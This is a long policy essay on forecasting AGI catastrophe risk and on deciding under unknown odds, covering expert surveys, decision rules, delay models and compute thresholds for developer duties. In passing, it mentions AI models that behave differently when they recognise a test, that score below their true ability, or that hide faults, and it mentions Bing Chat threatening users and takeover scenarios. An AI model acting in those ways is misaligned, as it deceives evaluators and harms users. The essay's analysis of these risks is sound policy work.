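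| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the corner applies only if progress is rapid, so it is not the panel's overall forecast. An expert who thought these two futures equally likely, and ruled out anything between them, would put the chance by 2100 at 6%. The 10% in AI Impacts' survey is a separate figure, for extinction or disempowerment at any time.

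The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panelists most often expected an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Experts also gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. They expected rapid progress to raise the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 from $46 billion to $70 billion.

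Members of the public put the chance of the 50-death event at only 35%. They were also less likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years (42%, compared with 57.5% of experts). Both answers make sense if the public expects AI to have smaller effects, good or bad.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more alarming estimates from 272 experts, gathered in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. They judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

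The institute's panel gave much lower odds. Its experts gave a 25% chance that the 50-death event comes by 2031 if it happens at all, which works out at about 16% overall. The gap is partly due to different definitions. The Delphi study's catastrophes included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but also, as IDM notes, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The 18 risks also overlap a great deal, because a single cyberattack could fall under several of them, so 85% is much too high. Even so, the two groups seem to have had different expectations for the next five years.

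### Individual estimates

Several people who work on AI have published much higher estimates than those in the surveys. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports others. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

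These numbers can't be ranked, because Irving gave no deadline, Hubinger gave ten years, and Williams assumed that nobody intervenes. Christiano's "coin flip" is the chance of a takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes the real chance is much lower. Many people might also survive a takeover, so it would not necessarily mean extinction.

Experts who estimate the risk often say they have little basis for their numbers. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and no set of similar events to count, so any figure is a subjective opinion. Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

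*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among the human researchers in the 2023 survey. The paper warns that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published expert surveys, so a minister should not treat their answer as an independent second opinion.

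### Why the answers differ

#### Wording

The oddest difference in the table of dates is between two groups in the same survey. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants when machines will be able to do every task and others when machines will be able to do every job. Jobs consist of tasks, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why. One possibility is that people asked about "every occupation" think of individual jobs, such as nursing or plumbing, while those asked about "every task" think of a clever computer.

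Survey forecasts also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves into one, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose one researcher is sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure of 2070. The average of their curves stays at 50% for the forty years in between, so an analyst could report almost any date in that period as the point where the chance reaches 50%, even though neither researcher expects AGI to arrive then.

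The institute's panel results are also easy to misread, because some questions ask experts what other panellists will say. In an earlier wave, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would describe AI in 2030 as matching a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected. The two differ because an expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the mistake and mentions a possible defence of such questions, that people may be more candid when asked about others than about themselves.

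Whether a forecast comes true can depend on its exact wording. In the same survey wave as the catastrophe questions, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, though to most people it would look like the event in question.

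#### Who answers

Nine out of ten researchers contacted by AI Impacts did not reply. If those who did were unusually worried, or unusually excited, the published medians are wrong by an unknown amount. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests how large the effect of self-selection can be. It reports that people who had come to a talk on AI existential risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar extinction question before the talk.

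Bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential. Researchers who thought the field had little potential would probably have left it.

Critics object, more basically, that knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to predict its effects on society. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reported criticism of the 2023 survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method had led people to underestimate how robust it was. Her survey may well be a sound record of what AI researchers believe, but that doesn't make them the right people to ask. The tournament's superforecasters, who had much less technical knowledge,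 gave much lower figures.

#### Interests

An AI company raising money benefits when investors believe its product will soon transform the world, so outsiders have reason to discount the dates its leaders give. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

But the same company also has a reason to play down the danger, because warnings might lead to regulation. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that warnings from inside the industry were "not a marketing stunt", and that executives voiced fears in private that they softened for the press. Other people have interests too. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously, and LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. These interests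 don't show that anyone is wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to gain.

#### Starting assumptions

Experts disagree even when they have the same evidence and answer the same question. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. Across all questions, the researchers found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts all agreed, their shared forecast would still be uncertain.

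The panel's written explanations show one reason its members disagreed about catastrophe. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protecting people before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others did not. Better measurements of AI models won't settle this question, because it is as much about politics as about AI.

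### How past forecasts have turned out

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but experts have made many smaller predictions about AI that can be checked. They have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

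The same thing nearly happened again in 2026. In April and May, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview.

Forecasters have also misjudged AI's progress in their own field. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two. By July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville admitted that a year earlier he had not thought AI was close.

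Cowen was closer to being right, though people have not clearly lost their lead over AI. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems in a contest on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. But four of the professionals each beat every AI system.

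Predictions about AI's effects on the world have more often been too bold. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need them. When Kokotajlo was working on *AI 2027*, his median estimate for when AI would be better than the best humans at everything was the end of 2027. He later moved it to the end of 2028. Other members of his team were closer to 2029–2031.

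These examples were chosen because they are memorable, so we can't tell from them how often experts err in each direction. But they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's point that adoption lags behind ability. Developers can work towards a fixed test, while replacing a radiologist means dealing with patients, colleagues, insurers and the law. If that is right, the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out, and a government should expect AI to pass its tests sooner than the experts say but be slower to believe that a job will disappear the following year.

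The date by which AI Impacts' surveys give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance has become earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters who know that next year's estimate will be earlier should make this year's earlier now. Three revisions are too few to prove that researchers have been slow to absorb the evidence, and different people answered each time, but it would not be very surprising if the next survey gave a date in the 2030s.

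### What a policymaker can infer

An average of the estimates depends heavily on how it is calculated. The two groups that debated for two months ended at 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of those figures is about 10%, while the geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for probabilities of very different sizes, is about 1.5%. The evidence does not favour either method, and an official who used either average would be relying on a number that neither group believes.

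The experts' disagreement shows only that at least one side is badly wrong, not that the danger is probably small. Suppose a minister is 90% confident in the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and 10% confident in the concerned group's estimate of 20%. Her own estimate should then be about 2.1%, nearly 18 times the sceptics' figure. To stay close to the sceptics' figure, she would have to be almost certain that the concerned group was mistaken, and the forecasters' record doesn't justify that much confidence in either group.

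The surveys are more useful on questions where people who disagree about extinction give similar answers. Experts and superforecasters both think it more likely than not that AI will cause at least one deadly or very expensive disaster by 2050. The institute's panel used a strict definition of AGI and gave a late median date for its arrival, but even its forecast implies about a 20% chance that AGI will exist by 2039. That is within the working life of a power station or hospital approved today.

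Governments can also ask forecasters to say in advance which results would change their minds, and then pay for the tests that would produce them. This is unlikely to settle the argument soon. The participants in the long debate named such results, but they expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts.

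## How to decide when the odds are unknown

Governments will have to decide what to do about AGI before experts agree on how dangerous it is. Doing nothing because the evidence is inconclusive is also a decision. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have developed several rules for choosing without agreed odds. These rules can lead to opposite policies on the same facts, so it helps to know the assumptions behind each one.

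### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" goes back to the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which warned that after a sudden leap in AI abilities, a government that had waited for proof might be unable to reduce the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted this warning in its advice to the state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the opposite danger, that governments entrench measures that don't work. A useless rule does little harm if it expires after two years, but it may last for decades once it has its own government department and consultants who make a living from it.

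Evidence lags because AI's abilities change faster than anyone can study their effects. A three-year study of how AI affects schoolchildren's reading would probably report on models that few people still used.

Some people conclude that governments should hold back. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and wrote that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what AI adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems. A group of seventeen researchers took a more careful position, asking for strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. That is sensible, because a ban should require stronger proof than a reporting requirement.

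Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the evidence will not automatically become public, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the incident, so outside researchers could not learn which of the company's decisions had led to the threats.

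A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count these successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine straight successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%, by the same calculation that shows how much a clean AI test can prove. The whole shuttle fleet's 24 successful flights were still compatible with a rate of about 12%.

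Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of people who opposed action on tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the American Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but people have also asked for more evidence of dangers that turned out to be imaginary. Casper and colleagues argue more persuasively that governments should begin with rules that help people find and study the risks. Officials can justify such rules without knowing how likely a disaster is.

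### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for acting without proof is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This doesn't require any particular action, so a government could accept the principle and still do nothing if it decided that every proposed measure cost too much.

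The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, applies it to AGI: "do not develop if safety is not proven". The commentary concedes that the rule would be hard to enforce if small teams could one day afford enough computing power. More fundamentally, no number of successful tests can prove a general-purpose system safe. For AGI, the strong form is therefore close to a permanent ban, unless someone decides how much evidence counts as proof.

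In 2000 the European Commission set out conditions for a moderate version of the precautionary principle. Precautionary measures should be proportionate to the level of protection a government has chosen, treat similar cases alike, and take account of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Officials should review the measures as evidence arrives and be able to say who must produce that evidence. A two-year limit on AI agents' access to bank payments could meet these conditions if it applied to every developer and required them to share their error records, but a permanent ban on all agents because one had lost some money would not.

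The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. If a hospital wants AI to read its scans, the principle forbids it because nobody has proved that it is safe. The principle also forbids leaving the scans with tired radiologists, since nobody has proved that safe either. Sunstein thought people miss the contradiction because they look at only some of the risks, often the unfamiliar ones. Delaying AGI also has risks. Mandel (2023) warns in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* that a civilisation too devoted to precaution might block a technology it would later need to survive another threat.

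Defenders have tried to repair the principle by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires consistency, so a precaution is acceptable only if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also rule it out. A version that applies only to plausible threats of mass death could forbid releasing a particular model without forbidding a year's wait, unless the wait also plausibly threatened mass death. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would avoid the worst case only when probabilities are unreliable, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the chance. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AGI, because people with cancer, for example, would care a great deal about a possible cure.

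Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harms, under which governments should take such harms very seriously even when they are unlikely. Where officials can't assign probabilities, they may be justified in avoiding the worst case, provided that this doesn't impose too great a burden or create comparable dangers. This principle avoids paralysis, but officials still have to decide how great a burden is acceptable.

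### Four rules applied to one choice

Officials can compare policies by listing possible futures and scoring each policy's outcome in each one. The scores below are illustrative. A halt scores zero, and higher numbers are better.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous and this shows early | AI is dangerous and this shows late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −500 | −500 |
| Release in stages | 70 | −20 | −400 |
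| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy's expected value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its probability. If the two kinds of danger are equally likely, full speed has the highest expected value when the total chance of danger is below about 9%, staged release when it is between 9% and 25%, and a halt when it is higher. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate ended at 0.12%, and the concerned group's figure was 20%. An official who accepted the sceptics' figure would choose full speed, while one who accepted the concerned group's would choose staged release, even if they agreed on every score in the table. Mandel doubts that anyone can calculate expected values with much confidence for threats to the whole species.

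Worst-case choice, which decision theorists call maximin, means choosing the policy whose worst score is highest, which here is a halt. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the choice would still be a halt if the chance of danger were one in a billion. That choice also depends on the assumption that a halt is harmless. If a halt could leave millions of people to die in a pandemic that AI would have stopped, its worst case would be terrible too.

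Under the least-regret rule, officials work out how far each policy would fall short of the best one in each future, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If they list only the first two futures, they choose staged release, because its largest shortfall is 30, compared with 100 for a halt and 500 for full speed. Adding the third future raises the largest shortfall for staged release to 400, and they choose a halt instead. The rule needs no probabilities, but its result can change whenever somebody thinks of another future, which is a serious weakness under deep uncertainty, when nobody has a complete list.

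Researchers at RAND developed a different approach called robust decision-making. Analysts test a policy against many possible futures, look for those in which it fails, and try to fix the policy. In the table, staged release fails if the danger shows late. Suppose the government could cut that loss from 400 to 60 by limiting what AI systems can access and keeping staff who can work without them. If these measures also lowered the score by 5 in every future, staged release would score 65, −25 and −65. The revised policy would have the smallest maximum regret, and the highest expected value when the chance of danger is between about 7% and 59%.

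People who disagree widely about the odds could therefore support the same policy, although someone who put the danger at 0.12% would still prefer developing AI at full speed. This makes robust decision-making the most useful of the four for AI, because officials can spend their time improving the options instead of arguing about the odds. Emergency planners do something similar when they buy equipment that would help in many different disasters. But the improvements have to work, and measures against a danger that appears late are hard to test.

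### When a delay pays for itself

A government can use a simple model to work out how much it needs to know before it delays a system. The system is dangerous with probability p, and going ahead with a dangerous system causes a loss L. A delay causes a loss c, whether or not the system is dangerous, and reveals any danger in time with probability q. If the government goes ahead, its expected loss is pL. If it delays, its expected loss is c + p(1 − q)L, because the danger may still go unnoticed. Delaying has the lower expected loss when p is greater than c/(qL).

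Suppose c is $5 billion and L is $10 trillion. That loss is less than a tenth of a year's world output, a very large disaster but far short of extinction. Now suppose a rival may release an equally dangerous system anyway, with probability r. The delay then prevents the loss only if the rival holds back, so the threshold for p has to be divided by 1 − r.

| Chance that the delay reveals the danger in time (q) | Delay pays if p exceeds, with no rival | Delay pays if p exceeds, with a 90% chance that a rival goes ahead |
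|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0% | Never | Never |

For the minister who gave some weight to both sides of the long debate, p was about 2.1%. She should delay only in the case with no rival and a q of 20%. Her choice depends at least as much on what she could learn during the delay and what others would do meanwhile as on the probability that experts argue about.

The model also partly addresses an objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who write in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. That may be right, but a government that delays needs to judge only whether p is above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.25%, it doesn't have to distinguish 2% from 20%, but the lack of data is a much bigger problem if the threshold is 25%.

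A delay is worth little if nobody learns from it. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives called on AI labs to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* connects their letter with the precautionary principle, here meaning slowing down and learning more when an activity could do irreparable harm. With a 1% chance of danger and the same L, a delay prevents an expected loss of $20 billion if q is 20%, but only $2 billion if q is 2%. Rules that produce evidence, like those Casper and colleagues propose, are valuable because they raise q.

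The model omits several costs and benefits. The most obvious is a false alarm, in which tests during the delay wrongly indicate that a safe system is dangerous. If a false alarm has a 1% chance of happening and would deprive society of benefits worth $1,000 billion, the lowest threshold in the table triples to about 0.75%. The model also leaves out the possibility that officials won't act on what they learn. But developers could use a delay to make the system safer, which would make the delay more valuable. And q should include only the extra chance of spotting the danger that comes from the delay, because careful monitoring might reveal some dangers without one.

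People may also die while they wait for the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay leads to 600,000 deaths. If extinction would kill all 8 billion people and q is 20%, the delay still saves lives on average when the chance of extinction is above about 0.04%. But if AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold rises to about 1.9%, or 19% if q is only 2%. So, at least if only people now alive count, someone who expects AI to bring enormous medical progress has to believe extinction is much more likely before a delay makes sense.

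### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting can be better even when going ahead has a positive expected value. They were writing about natural areas that nobody could restore after development, but the reasoning also applies to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

Suppose a company can publish an AI model now, with no way to recall it, or wait a year and find out whether it is harmful. Publishing now brings a benefit of 2 in the first year. After that, it brings 20 if the model proves harmless, which has an 80% chance, and a loss of 50 if it proves harmful. Publishing now is therefore worth 2 + 16 − 10 = 8 on average. If the company waits, it gives up the 2 but publishes only a harmless model, so waiting is worth 16 on average, twice as much. If the company could recall a harmful model after the first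 year, publishing now would be worth 18, and there would be no reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

The argument assumes that the company can learn about the harm without publishing. If the harm appears only in use, a limited release that the company can withdraw is better than waiting or publishing. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because patients may die before a treatment arrives. Rules, too, can be hard to repeal. Option value is therefore a reason to put expiry dates on rules as well as to be cautious about AI.

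*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The paper concludes that it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

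Their worked example assumes a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. The disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. By their formula, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

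In the model, society should adopt a better technology more slowly for two reasons. The damage is assumed to grow with the technology's abilities, and fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that society loses little in comparison by waiting a short time. The abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits this result to cases where the damage would be large. The model also implies that companies adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time, possibly alongside a tax on its use elsewhere.

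The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. If use is the main source of evidence, faster adoption could be better, especially where users can switch back. In the model, years without damage also count as evidence of safety, which would be a mistake if a system hid its faults until it was more powerful. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would also give little protection in Christiano's scenario, in which the danger begins inside an AI company.

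### Fat tails

A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are much more likely than everyday experience suggests. The death toll of wars is an example, because a few wars have killed thousands of times as many people as a typical one. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult.

Suppose each tenfold increase in a disaster's death toll makes it only five times less likely. If a disaster that kills a million people has a 1% chance, it contributes 10,000 expected deaths. One that kills ten million contributes 20,000, one that kills 100 million contributes 40,000, and one that kills a billion contributes 80,000. An analyst who ignored the least likely disaster as too remote would therefore miss more than half of the expected deaths.

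The economist Martin Weitzman took this much further in a 2009 paper on climate change. He showed that, under certain assumptions about the tail and about how people value avoiding ruin, there is no limit to what society should pay to avoid a catastrophe. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result depends on assuming, among other things, that people would give up almost anything to remove a tiny risk of ruin. People accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road. The benefits of AI may also have a fat tail, and nobody has measured the tail of either the benefits or the harms.

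A catastrophe can justify a lot of spending even if it is unlikely and the loss would be finite. Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) put the present value of all future output at more than $2,000 trillion, based on world output of $70 trillion a year. If technology had a 10% chance of destroying a tenth of that value within a century, insurance against the loss would be worth at least $200 billion a year. But the 10% was an estimate by participants at a 2008 conference and covered all technologies. With a 1% chance, the same calculation would give $20 billion a year.

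### How much risk the benefits could justify

The delay model requires an estimate of the value of AI's benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. In its first model, AI raises people's consumption by 10% a year but brings an annual risk of extinction. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is less than the 10% gain. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption, so the break-even risk today is about 1.7% a year.

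At an extinction risk of 2% a year, society should therefore stop using AI at once. At 1%, it should continue for a while and then stop, because people have more to lose by dying as they get richer. When to stop depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value to people. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling however rich people become, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk. Jones describes the annual risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up".

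His second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in different cases:

| γ | 10% growth, no health gain | Infinite consumption, no health gain | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, but longer life justifies a great deal. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Greater concern for future generations makes society more cautious if AI brings no health gain, but if AI lengthens lives, it makes society willing to take a risk of about 90%, because future people would live longer too.

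These limits compare having AI now with never having it, but Jones notes that it may be better to wait until people can reduce the risk. Adding a wait to his equations can change the answer. With γ at 2, 10% growth and the halved death rate, a 10% risk is worth taking if the only alternative is no AI at all. But it would be better to wait a year if that reduced the risk to 9.5%, or ten years if that reduced it to 5%. Such results can easily be wrong. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, extends Jones's model to pauses. In 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind the table of best pauses. With the corrected code, a pause was best in some cases.

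Jones also treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. If they are right, the limits should be lower.

Governments can also pay to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how effective the spending was. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% was justified even if future generations were given no weight. The working-paper version compares this with Covid-19, when the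 United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes one of the strongest arguments for accepting risk. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. If successful surgery would give someone 1,400 more years instead of 40, accepting any risk of death below 97% would raise their life expectancy. Bostrom's fuller models also allow for progress in safety and for extra years being worth less than earlier ones, but still often favour accepting a high risk. In many of them, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully (see also Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

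The surgery comparison leaves out an important point about consent, because a patient can refuse an operation, while a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk on everyone's behalf. Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gains, since it could rise under a policy that killed 97% of people and gave the rest enormously long lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the push for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whom Bostrom's argument is supposed to benefit, but at 58 he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that he has not analysed which timing would minimise existential risk, and that factors outside his paper also matter to the overall decision.

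### Whether AGI fits existing concepts of risk

A 2024 article in *AI and Society* claimed that AGI does not fit existing concepts of risk. That is true of the concept insurers use, in which risk is probability multiplied by severity. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties rather than risks of this kind.

Such a calculation needs a known harm and a way to test for it. In Fry's example, meat inspectors know they are protecting the public from food poisoning, and they can test for salmonella. The EU's AI Act also sorts many AI systems by their use, with stricter rules for uses such as hiring and border control than for low-risk ones. This is hard to do for AGI, because it would have no particular use from which to work out the danger.

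But the claim goes too far if it means that governments have no suitable concepts. In 1921, Knight described uncertainty in which the odds can't be measured. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that people can't estimate the odds from past frequencies or rely on trial and error for engineered viruses and attempts to alter the climate, as well as for AGI. Mandel calls AGI an "extreme version" of an old problem in statistics, which is that the probability of an event depends on which past events one compares it with. Human extinction by AI has no close comparisons, so people rely on loose analogies.

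AGI is more unusual because the hazard might respond to the precautions. Unlike a flood, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Police and armies have long dealt with human opponents who do the same, but an AI developer might face such behaviour in thousands of copies of its own product without knowing whether the product has any hostile aim.

Officials therefore need to change what they record more than they need a new theory. A national risk register that gave a single probability for damage from AGI would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Recording the range of estimates, the evidence that would change them, and the policies that would make sense at both ends of the range would be more useful.

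## What developers must do before harm occurs

Most product safety rules are based on what a product is for, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose. Lawmakers have instead based developers' duties on things they can measure, mainly the computing power used to train a model and the size of the company that trains it.

By December 2026 the European Union and California had rules of this kind in force, and New York and Illinois had enacted their own. These rules mostly require the developers they cover to write a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Those requirements are a reasonable start against known dangers but do less to protect against unforeseen ones.

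### What should trigger a duty

Training computation is the most common trigger, because a developer can work it out before training starts. A standard estimate for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while California's law applies only above 10²⁶. The developer of this model would therefore have extra duties in the EU, but California's law would not cover the model.

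Training computation is easy to calculate but only loosely connected to danger. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. Training methods also improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, developers will need only a tenth as much after about three years and four months. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, which is one source of recent gains.

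A revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but it can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. California's heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, also uses spending as a threshold. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill's middle tier covers developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would therefore fall below that tier.

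Testing a model's abilities comes closest to measuring the danger itself. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses classified tests of cybersecurity ability to decide which models qualify for a voluntary government review, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). But a developer gets the results only after training the model, and the model may score below its true ability. Tests also cover only the dangerous abilities that someone has thought of.

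Rules based on intended use, such as the AI Act's stricter rules for hiring software, suit narrow products. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which might rank job applicants for one customer and write malware for another.

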